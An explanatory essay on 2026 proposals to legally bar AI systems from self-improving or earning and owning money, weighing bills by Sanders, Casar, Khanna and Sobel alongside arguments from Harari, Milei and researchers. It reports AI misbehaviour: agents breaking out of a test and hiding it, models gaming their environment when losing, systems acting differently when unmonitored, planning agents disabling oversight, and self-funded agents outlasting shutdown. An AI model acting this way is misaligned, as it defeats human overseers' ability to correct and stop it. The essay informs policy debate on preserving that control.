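# Should AI Systems Be Barred from Improving Themselves or Earning Money on Their Own? The Case For and Against Legal Prohibitions

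## What it would mean to bar an AI from improving itself or earning money

Two kinds of legal prohibition on artificial intelligence came up for debate in 2026. One would forbid AI systems to make themselves or their successors more capable without human approval. The other would keep AI systems from earning and owning money in their own right. The worry behind the first dates to the mid-1960s, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". This remained speculation for half a century. Legislators took it up once AI companies began to hand parts of their own research to the models they had built. By 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of "a dangerous tipping point", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).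 The second prohibition has had less attention, partly because the law in most places already treats an AI system as property rather than an owner.

### How developers build a model

Today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training. First, their computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights after each batch to make later predictions more accurate. Then the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in code, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The developer tests the result and, if satisfied, releases it. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so a model does not become more capable just by being used. Someone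 or something has to train it further, give it better tools or build a new model.

Each stage involves many decisions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and collect data. Somebody also has to raise money and rent hardware. People used to do all of this, but AI models now do some of it. For instance, they grade other models' answers on a massive scale, and one company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Other parts look harder to hand over. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence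 soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

The first of two recurring examples is a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) that writes the training code for its successor and tests that code in small trial runs. Anyone can already have an AI system do a toy version of this. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could. The system did the whole job from that one request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several. The resulting model was poor, which did not surprise him given how small it had to be.

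### How an agent acts

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as opening a web page or running a program. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or somebody stops it. What an agent can affect depends largely on which accounts it can use. For example, it can write to suppliers if it has an email login and spend money if it has payment credentials.

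The second running example is an agent that operates an online shop from its own account. It picks the goods, sets prices, answers customers and pays suppliers. A person decided to open the shop, wrote the instructions and handed over the credentials, and a payment company agreed to process the sales. After that, the agent makes nearly every individual decision. Here, "its own account" means an account that the agent operates but that is registered in the name of its principal, the human or company that the agent acts for and that is legally responsible for it.

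### A scale of human involvement

An AI system takes a step autonomously when no human decides on that step or can review it in time. Other writers define autonomy by goals. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, borrow a three-level scale on which a system achieves objectives set by others at the first level, adapts to changes in its environment at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. They call a system fully autonomous when it is at the third level and no human exercises responsible oversight. This definition would miss much of what legislators worry about. A shop agent whose owner specified its goal in full detail never gets past the second level, but it may still place a thousand orders that nobody has reviewed.

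For legal purposes it is more useful to ask where the human stands.

| Human involvement | The successor's training code | The online shop |
|---|---|---|
| A human does it | An engineer writes the code, perhaps with snippets from the model | The owner orders stock and sets prices |
| A human approves each step | The model writes and tests changes; an engineer accepts or rejects each one | The agent proposes each order; the owner confirms it |
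| A human reviews afterwards | The model changes the code and launches runs; engineers read a report later | The agent trades freely; the owner reads the accounts on Friday |
| The human is absent | The model designs and trains the successor and puts it to work unchecked | The agent trades and spends the proceeds, and nobody looks |

The first example ordinarily belongs in the second row, because an engineer still has to accept the code. The shop belongs in the third. Either can move to a lower row without any change in the technology if the engineer gets too busy to review the code or the owner stops reading the accounts.

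Some cases in the third row count as autonomous action and others don't, depending on whether a person can still reverse the action when she reviews it. An owner who spots a foolish order on Friday may be able to cancel it, but if the money can't be recovered, she can only record what happened. The same is true when engineers discover a flaw in training code after the successor is already in use.

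One project can also fit several rows at once. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an April 2026 safety research project in which humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude-powered agents then designed every experiment, so whether the project counts as autonomous depends on the step.

The second row is less secure than it looks. Conitzer points out that people may approve steps they no longer understand because the AI system argues that the steps are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a system more capable than they are. Toner and colleagues add that as AI does more of the research, the process is likely to produce less that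 humans can read and leave them less time to read it. The scale therefore shows who has formal authority, but not how much control they have in practice.

### Self-improvement and autonomous earning

Self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own capability or builds a more capable successor. It becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI) when each improved system uses its greater capability to produce the next. In full RSI, humans play no part in designing or building the successor.

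People often use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for the fully autonomous version. Anthropic defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its successor, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) likewise describes AI building better models without human involvement. Conitzer's definition doesn't specify whether humans take part. He recounts that his working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 was supposed to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI, but soon found that its members had to settle what they meant by the term, including whether it applied if humans still did some of the steps, only supplied the hardware, or only approved proposals. A law against RSI in the loose sense would cover much of what AI companies do now, while a law against it in the strict sense would cover nothing that exists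 yet, at least if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right. He wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

An AI system earns autonomously when it gains money or assets and it, rather than a human, decides how to use them. Suppose an AI agent runs a shop. If the shop's owner collects the profit each month, the agent is earning for her, however much discretion it has in making sales. If the agent keeps the profit and chooses what to spend it on, it is earning autonomously, even though the money is still legally hers. A rule about who owns the money may therefore have little effect on who controls it, and vice versa.

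### Why the two prohibitions belong together

Leverage is the power to change what people do by controlling something they need, want or fear losing. An AI agent that runs a shop and pays a few freelancers has a little leverage over them. A model has some over its developer if the engineers can no longer maintain their own code without it. A system can have leverage whether or not it wants to use it.

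People will pay more for the work of a more capable AI system, and the system could use that money to rent computing power and improve itself further. Computing power was a good part of what Conitzer's home-made model lacked. The sums are not always large, since the agents in Anthropic's research project used roughly $18,000 worth of computing, which a successful online shop could conceivably earn. Greater capability and independent income also both loosen human control. A more capable system's work is harder to check, and a system with its own money could pay for the computers it runs on, so its principal could no longer stop it just by ceasing to pay.

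An AI does not always need to earn money to improve itself. A model inside a frontier company needs no money of its own to build a successor, because the company supplies the hardware, and training a frontier model costs far more than any shop run by an AI is likely to make in profit. A ban on earning would do almost nothing to slow self-improvement at the companies where it is most advanced. It would matter more for agents operating outside these companies, whose access to computing depends on what someone will pay for. An agent can also cause trouble with money without improving itself, so one can consistently support either prohibition and reject the other.

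### Four legal tools

Headlines tend to call every restrictive bill a ban, but legislators have at least four instruments, and they work differently.

A prohibition forbids an activity with no end date, so a developer could never let a model build its successor unsupervised, however good the safeguards became. A moratorium forbids the activity until a set date or until a condition is met, in which case its length depends on how hard the condition is to meet and who decides that it has been met. A licence allows the activity for those an authority has approved, usually on terms, and applicants must show beforehand that they meet those terms. A duty to report allows everyone to carry out the activity but requires them to tell the authority about it, or about what goes wrong. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not aimed at self-improvement, would create such a duty by requiring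 reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

Real proposals mix these approaches. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, which makes it a moratorium followed by a licence (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, temporarily pause the most advanced development, and require federal approval after that (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

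### The law in December 2026

No country appears to have enacted a ban on self-improving AI. The two American measures are only proposals, and the Los Angeles Times thought the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament have backed a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Burnham's statement of 30 November asked for international agreement on human control but did not announce a prohibition. The European Union's AI Act treats AI that develops AI as a key concern, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, but its list of forbidden practices does not include self-improvement. Nor does any country seem to have passed a general ban on autonomous earning.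 However, AI systems generally lack legal personhood, the standing to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name, and some American states, including Utah and Idaho, deny it to them by statute. Without legal personhood, the shop agent cannot own the shop, but it can still run it.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous self-improvement think that people would lose the ability to understand and correct AI systems that build their own successors, and Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their demand for human oversight. Those who would bar AI systems from earning and owning fear that a system with its own funds would not depend on anyone who could switch it off. Advocates of limits and conditions would slow self-improvement and inspect it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable"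 and instead proposes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement. Opponents of any prohibition, most prominently President Trump, see AI as a race that the United States must win against China and as a source of growth larger than the Industrial Revolution, a comparison Trump made in a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Defenders of economic rights for AI systems argue that a system that can lawfully own things and make contracts has something to lose, and therefore has a reason to keep its agreements with people.

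## The case for banning autonomous self-improvement

I. J. Good's 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who now want a prohibition doubt that it would be that docile. According to the Wikipedia article *Superintelligence ban*, later writers including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could quickly get beyond human oversight.

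In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing drew up a list of "red lines" for AI. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. One red line was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This included creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that built its successor without approval would cross the line even if it never changed its own weights. Another was that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", which could cover accumulating money.

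The next prominent appeal came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Bengio and Hinton signed again, this time alongside Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak.

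### The argument in outline

Supporters put the case in different ways, but most versions come down to these steps:

1. AI systems can come to do the research that improves AI systems.
2. Improvement then goes faster than people can review it.
3. A flaw in one generation's goals can pass to the next and become harder to see.
4. A system far more capable than its makers has leverage they can't match.
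5. Losing control of such a system may be irreversible.
6. So the law should forbid the loop before it closes, that is, before each system can produce a better one without people.

People can accept this without thinking disaster is likely. Someone who gives each of the five factual claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, puts the chance that all five are true at about 17 per cent, which is high for a risk this serious. Some supporters are much more pessimistic. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

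### Whether AI systems can do the research

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar say AI models have already shown, in recent months, the ability to automate research towards smarter AI. They make the claim in a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. AI research looks easier to automate than most sciences because much of it consists of writing code, running it and reading a score.

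However, a model that can do many of a researcher's tasks may still be unable to do the whole job. Somebody has to decide which of fifty ideas should get scarce computing time, and experiments take just as long to run when a machine designs them. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines, which is true almost by definition. But it doesn't follow that a machine better at only some of those activities could become better at the rest by itself.

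Representative Ro Khanna, who wants a ban, concedes that the technology does not exist yet. "We shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it," he said, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Supporters can also point out that humans could lose control while still doing some of the work, for example if engineers only supply the hardware and sign a form. These are fair replies, but the case for a ban still depends on a forecast.

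### Whether review would keep up

A frontier model that writes its successor's training code might propose 40 changes a day, as many as its engineers have time to read. If the successor proposes 400 a day, each more intricate, the company can hire more engineers, approve changes in batches or have another AI system check them. But it can't multiply its staff by ten with every generation, and if it approves changes in batches, nobody has really read the code.

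Hardware may limit the pace, though. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months no matter how fast another model writes the code, and people could use that time to inspect what they are about to build. AI reviewers that they have good reason to trust could help them check more than they could read themselves.

Supporters of a ban answer that a company racing its rivals will be tempted to skip the inspection. AI reviewers help only if they don't share the builder's flaws, and two models from the same company may well share them. I think the objection still weakens this step considerably, because falling behind is then partly a choice. A law could require companies to stop and inspect without banning self-improvement, so people who favour milder limits can accept this step too.

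### Whether flaws would pass from one generation to the next

A model can influence its successor's goals without intending to. Suppose a model slightly prefers answers that look finished to answers that are right. If the developer uses it to grade its successor's work, the successor gets rewarded for answers that look finished. Because the successor is more capable, its wrong answers will fool a more expert reader. Every step seems normal, and the engineers see scores going up.

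An experiment shows that traits can also spread through material that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a language model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers with no reference to owls, and trained a second model on the sequences. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from about 12 per cent. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect largely vanished when the two models had different base models, so it may matter less for a successor that a company trains from scratch, though a flawed grader could still reward the wrong answers.

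There are two good reasons to doubt that flaws would build up. First, developers test every generation afresh, and a more capable assistant might find faults that people had missed. Second, a model with goals of its own might avoid creating a more capable successor because, like its makers, it would have no guarantee that the successor would share its goals.

The trouble with the second reason is that the model's caution would protect its own goals, not ours. If it found a way to pass those goals on intact, people would be worse off. Testing works only if a model behaves the same way when it detects no monitoring. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July tried to hide what they were doing.

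The case for a ban depends most on the claim that engineers can't yet reliably read a model's goals. If they were able to, they could discard a flawed successor no matter how fast it had arrived. Supporters of a ban don't want to let AI systems build their successors until engineers can do this.

### Whether people could take back control

The obvious objection to claims about AI leverage is that people own the computers, so a company can shut down even a highly intelligent system by cutting the power.

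Supporters think a widely used model would be hard to switch off because, by the time its owner had a reason to do so, customers and perhaps hospitals would depend on it, and the owner's engineers might no longer be able to do its work. A sufficiently capable system might also break into other computers or persuade people to help it. A speech supporting the proposed British ban, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations.

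This is a big jump from the earlier steps, because a system that is good at AI research isn't necessarily good at politics or hacking. Supporters of a ban can reply that today's models are general-purpose and tend to improve at many things together, but the extent of this is uncertain.

The claim that a loss of control would be permanent goes further than some supporters' comparisons suggest. Sanders has compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People contained Chernobyl, and pandemics end, but an AI system outside human control could resist correction, so the first serious mistake might also remove the means of fixing it.

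Critics expect smaller failures to come first and give people time to learn, but Sanders and Casar think the companies have already ignored their warnings. According to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

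Supporters also argue that Congress can repeal a ban that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo a loss of control. Delay can also do permanent harm, however. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in a statement from ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs. If a ban delayed those breakthroughs, some patients could die waiting for them. Casar replies that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. Whether that answers Castro depends on how many of the benefits require the most advanced systems, which neither man can know.

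### Why forbid it in advance?

Someone who accepts the arguments so far could still prefer inspections or licences to a ban. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

Supporters reply that nobody can say beforehand which improvement will let an AI system keep improving itself without human help, so a rule that applies only after a dangerous result may come too late. They also expect a company that has spent billions on a self-improving system to find reasons to keep it running. Casar rejects voluntary commitments based on how much risk each company is willing to take, and points out that other industries don't work this way.

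If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, a ban might only mean that a Chinese company loses control of AI instead of an American one. Khanna thinks Beijing would want a ban too, because a more closed society has more to fear from AI that nobody controls. He proposes a treaty with verification and monitoring of the leading laboratories. He may be right about Beijing's interests, but a government can fear losing control of AI and still fear a rival's lead more, so the shared interest makes an agreement possible but doesn't make it likely.

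The argument also supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one, because it relies on people being unable to check what a more capable system will do. If researchers learned to check, most of the reason for the ban would be gone. The 2025 statement allows for this, and Scholz, despite his pessimism, endorsed a ban on superintelligence only "for the foreseeable future".

### Banning the activity or banning the result

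The Beijing scientists wanted to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human approval, while the 2025 statement would stop people from building a certain kind of system by any method. People often group the two proposals together, but they would apply differently to the same project.

| Project | Ban on unsupervised self-improvement | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes its successor's code; engineers approve every change; the successor is slightly better | Allowed | Allowed |
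| A model builds a slightly better successor unsupervised | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Engineers build a superintelligent system themselves | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A model starts an unsupervised loop that ends in superintelligence | Forbidden from the first round | Forbidden, but perhaps noticed only near the end |

The last row is the main reason to ban autonomous self-improvement as well as certain systems. Each round of self-improvement might produce a legal system until one round produces an illegal one. The third row is the best reason not to ban only self-improvement, because people could lose control of a system they had built entirely by hand.

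### What the proposals would do

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the clearest attempt to ban autonomous self-improvement. It would forbid recursive self-improvement and also bar models from changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, Stan reported, citing CNBC's account of a summary. The limit on changing objectives addresses the worry about flawed goals, since a model that altered its objectives could do a lot of damage without becoming more capable. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside the companies would report to it.

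Khanna said he had drawn on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on what AI executives wanted. On 29 September the bill was still a plan, according to Common Dreams. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary.

Sanders and Casar got further, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill mainly bans an outcome, superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that exists. A pause on other advanced systems would start at once and last until the agency had staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause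 AI and jail violators* (2026).

It is less clear whether the bill bans self-improvement as such. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement. His press statement promised an immediate halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Roll Call likewise described a ban on systems with certain "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to modify their own functions. But Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, called that ability a warning sign to watch for.

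These would be quite different laws. If the ability is only a warning sign, the new agency would have to look out for it but might still let a company go ahead. If the bill bans systems that have the ability, a company could break the law by owning a model that could modify itself, even if the model never did. The distinction would matter little until companies started applying for charters, because the pause would stop work on the most advanced systems anyway, but after that it would matter a lot.

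Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Sanders had proposed a less direct measure in March. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. That would restrict the computing power available for self-improvement, but also for everything else, and companies could keep using the data centres they already had.

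In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill also bans the result. Supporters present it as a matter of sovereignty, and the speech that Pinsent Masons reported used the Brexit slogan "take back control". ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such bans, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar measures. The government opposes the bill, which is a serious obstacle because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

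### A ban on long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell had proposed another target for a ban in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. Their target was a type of design, the long-term planning agent, which they defined as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. They argued that developers should not be allowed to build long-term planning agents capable enough to be dangerous, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

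Their argument begins with a developer who trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over many years, while people can withhold the reward if they dislike what it does. A sufficiently capable agent could expect to collect more by making those people unable to stop it. This could happen even if the agent hated no one and the developer had made no mistake in the ordinary sense. Cohen and his co-authors thought the same incentive would arise for capable long-term planners generally, because almost any distant goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere.

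They thought testing would not solve the problem. If the test gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets one. They therefore wanted regulators to stop developers from building the agent, rather than wait for it to fail a test.

The proposal would apply whether or not a system improves itself, so it would cover a dangerous agent that people had built without help from AI. Khanna's bill would fill a gap in the proposal by covering models that might help build better models without planning far ahead. Both concerns apply to an AI system that does research with the long-term goal of producing the best possible successor. Such a system would have a reason to keep its engineers from interrupting the work, even if nobody had told it to value its own survival.

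## The case for barring AI systems from earning and owning

An AI system could make itself hard to interrupt by paying its own bills. People who would bar AI systems from earning money and owning property worry about what even a fairly ordinary agent could do with a bank balance, because money buys most of the things that make a person or company hard to stop. This worry doesn't depend on the system planning decades ahead or being able to build its own successor.

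### How money becomes leverage

Suppose the agent running the online shop also decides how to spend the profit. It can start by buying computing power. Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that even an agent that only wanted to read Proust would need some. With more, the shop agent could run extra copies of itself or, if it had the skill, train a better model.

It can also hire people, which makes up for its lack of a physical body. A technician can install a server for it and a freelancer can make its phone calls, and neither needs to know that the client is a machine. It could hire a lawyer to contest a frozen account or look for a country with weaker rules, though for now it would have to do so in its principal's name or through a company. With a lot more money, it could pay for lobbying. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects that companies run entirely by AI could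 sue in court and donate to political campaigns, according to La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026).

An agent's spending gives it leverage once other people would lose money by acting against it. A freelancer who gets a third of her income from the shop has a reason to object when its owner talks of closing it, and so does the landlord of its warehouse. That reason holds even if they don't like the agent or think it deserves to continue, and even if it never asks for their support. People defend a polluting factory for the same reason if it employs half the town.

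An agent with savings can also keep running after its principal cancels her credit card, as long as someone will still sell it computing power.

### What a small surplus would buy

If the shop makes $3,000 a month after the agent has paid its suppliers and $500 for its own running costs, and a high-end AI chip rents for $2 an hour, the surplus would rent 1,500 chip-hours a month, enough to keep two chips running continuously. In six months the agent could save the $18,000 that the agents in Anthropic's research project spent on computing. If training a frontier model takes 20,000 chips running for 90 days, or about 43 million chip-hours, the agent would have to save for 2,400 years to train one.

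The agent could instead reinvest its surplus in more stock and advertising. The table shows the monthly surplus if each $100 reinvested adds either $1 or $5 to every later month's surplus.

| Time | No reinvestment | $1 per $100 | $5 per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| After 1 year | $3,000 | $3,400 | $5,400 |
| After 3 years | $3,000 | $4,300 | $17,400 |
| After 5 years | $3,000 | $5,500 | $56,000 |

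With $56,000 a month, the agent could rent 19 chips around the clock and still pay 28 freelancers $1,000 each. It would need almost 16 years of growth at this rate before it could afford 20,000 chips, and very few shops grow that fast for that long. Pearson also expects agents to compete with one another, which would lower the price of what they sell and raise the price of computing. The middle column may be more realistic.

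However, the agent needs very little growth to become independent of its principal. One month's surplus would cover its running costs for another six months, even if it sold nothing. The fear of a self-funding agent, unlike the fear of its political influence, therefore doesn't depend on the agent getting rich.

### A system that can't be starved of funds

The first argument for a ban is that AI systems with their own income are harder to control. People end many projects by no longer paying for them. This method is crude, but it works even if nobody understands the project or notices that something has gone wrong. An agent that its owner has forgotten will stop when the money runs out, unless it earns its own.

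Pearson describes several ways an agent could end up with nobody responsible for it. Its owner might die, disappear, or release it on purpose. Agents might also create other agents in a chain so long that nobody can trace the last one back to a person. If only a principal can hold the money, an abandoned agent should eventually run out of it.

Critics can reply that there are other ways to switch off an agent. The developer can withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own computers, the hosting company can delete the software, and a bank can freeze the account. Savings don't make an agent more dangerous if it obeys orders to stop, and an agent that disobeys such orders is unlikely to respect a rule about property. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) accepts that legal rights might help a rogue agent accumulate wealth, but adds that a sufficiently powerful AI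 system might do so without them.

Supporters can reasonably answer that a ban would also bind the people who deal with the agent. The other methods work only if somebody notices a problem and acts, and a hosting company has little reason to look for problems with a customer that pays on time. A ban would give the company a simple test, which is whether an accountable human is behind the account. The test would do more against careless or abandoned agents than against a very capable one that could steal or hide money. It would also do little about an owner who never checks the account and lets the agent spend money that is still legally hers.

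### A chief executive that can't go to prison

The second argument, about accountability, comes from Harari's June 2026 column in the Financial Times, which responded to a plan by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let companies operate with no human in charge. Harari wrote that human chief executives worry about their company going bankrupt, but as living beings they worry even more about spending ten years in prison. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes him as writing that an AI chief executive would be "a purely corporate entity" and that "it is unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check". He thought an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy, its equivalent of death, would presumably "be willing to do anything to avoid that fate".

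Harari argues that an AI chief executive would have only its existence to lose and would do anything to keep it. Milei's official reply, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), argues that an AI system facing death has more at stake than an executive facing prison, so it should prefer to stay within the law. Harari also warns that AI systems would be experts at finding loopholes. Milei answers that people exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron scandal.

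Milei is right that fear of bankruptcy can deter, but it deters a healthy company much better than a failing one. Suppose the shop agent has $20,000 and can make an extra $5,000 by selling untested heaters, with a one-in-ten chance of a fire that does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $200,000. But the agent can't pay more than it has, so it expects to lose only $2,000, less than the $5,000 it would make. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Pearson credits Steven Shavell with formalising it.

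If the agent also expects the shop to earn another $100,000, a fire would cost it $120,000 in all. Its expected loss rises to $12,000, so it should leave the heaters alone, as Milei would predict. If the shop is about to fail, the agent has no future profits to protect, and the heaters might save the shop. This is the case that worries Harari. A human owner in the same position would be tempted too, but she could still go to prison even if her company could not be saved.

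There is little evidence on how a real AI system would respond to a fine. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that Harari cited experiments by Palisade Research in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek exploited flaws in their environment when they were likely to lose a competitive task. But those models had no savings that a court could take. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, says that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system works like fining a person. He sees this as a reason to keep companies responsible for their systems.

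Brakel also worries about people hiding behind AI systems. A company could set up a separate AI entity, let it take risks the company wouldn't take in its own name, and let it fail when things went wrong. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, who wants Ohio to deny AI systems personhood, shares this concern. He wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States.

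AI Frontiers raises the opposite problem, that a victim may find it hard to hold anybody liable if an agent causes harm and no human was careless. A legislature could solve this by making the principal pay regardless of fault, a rule known as strict liability. But if no principal can be found, it would help the victim for the agent to have its own assets, which is one reason some scholars want to let AI systems own property.

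### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the third argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems can do most of what people do, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if the AI systems behave well and nobody decides to neglect people.

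Suppose shops run by AI agents undercut shops run by people. The remaining owners lose customers until they let agents make their decisions too, and soon agents are choosing the suppliers, many of which are also run by agents. The government gets more of its revenue from automated firms and less from wages, so it gives more weight to those firms' interests. Some of the firms spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit automated trade. Although each owner and minister has acted sensibly, people end up with much less say over what the economy produces.

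Milei thinks the market would prevent the worst of this. He argues that if most people became too poor to buy what AI companies sold, demand would fall behind supply and the economy would "simply grind to a halt". He also expects AI to make it easier to start a business, which would lead to many small firms instead of a few dominant ones.

But automated firms can sell electricity, data and computing power to each other, and they could keep doing so while people had little to spend. Making the firms smaller wouldn't help much, since many small firms can leave people out of their decisions as thoroughly as a few large ones.

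A harder objection is that a ban on AI ownership might not prevent any of this, since every shop in the example could belong to a human throughout. Supporters can reply that human owners at least receive the income, which a government can tax and share out, and that owners who have kept their legal rights can take decisions back. These are real advantages, but an owner whose rivals all use agents may not be able to afford to take decisions back. If gradual disempowerment is the main worry, limiting what people delegate makes more sense than forbidding AI systems to own things.

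### Companies already own and earn

Companies aren't human either, and they own property, earn money and can outlive their founders. The Irish Times argues that they already operate as non-human intelligences that pursue profit regardless of the damage to human life. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) discusses companies as "almost automated entities" under boards with little freedom of action. If people can live with companies, it isn't obvious why they couldn't live with AI systems that own things.

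The comparison between AI systems and companies holds for much of the case. Companies hire lawyers and lobbyists, and their workers and suppliers defend them when somebody wants to close them, so it is already familiar how money leads to leverage. Companies also show that an owner needn't be conscious to be useful. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) explains that legal systems have extended personhood to companies largely for practical reasons, such as accountability and administrative efficiency. He doesn't think these reasons are yet strong enough to justify personhood for AI.

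But companies are made up of people. A clerk can refuse to falsify the accounts, or report the manager who asked her to. AI Frontiers, which opposes the personhood bans, acknowledges that fines deter companies because the people in them fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. A company's profits also ultimately belong to human shareholders, whereas an AI system that earned autonomously would decide for itself how to use the money. Brakel adds that a company acts at the speed of the people who direct it, while an AI system could have thousands of near-identical copies overnight.

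Harari and Milei both cite the Dutch East India Company, which received legal personhood in 1602. Milei admires the limited liability it pioneered. Harari notes that in 1619 the company captured and burned Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, then built its own city there. Milei replies that the Dutch state was to blame because it had given the company military force and the right to make treaties.

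He has a point, since no American or Argentine company has such powers today. But the men who burned Jayakarta were human, and the possibility of prison evidently didn't restrain them. The episode supports Harari's fear of wealth without accountability, but it also shows that putting a human in charge achieves little if no court will punish him.

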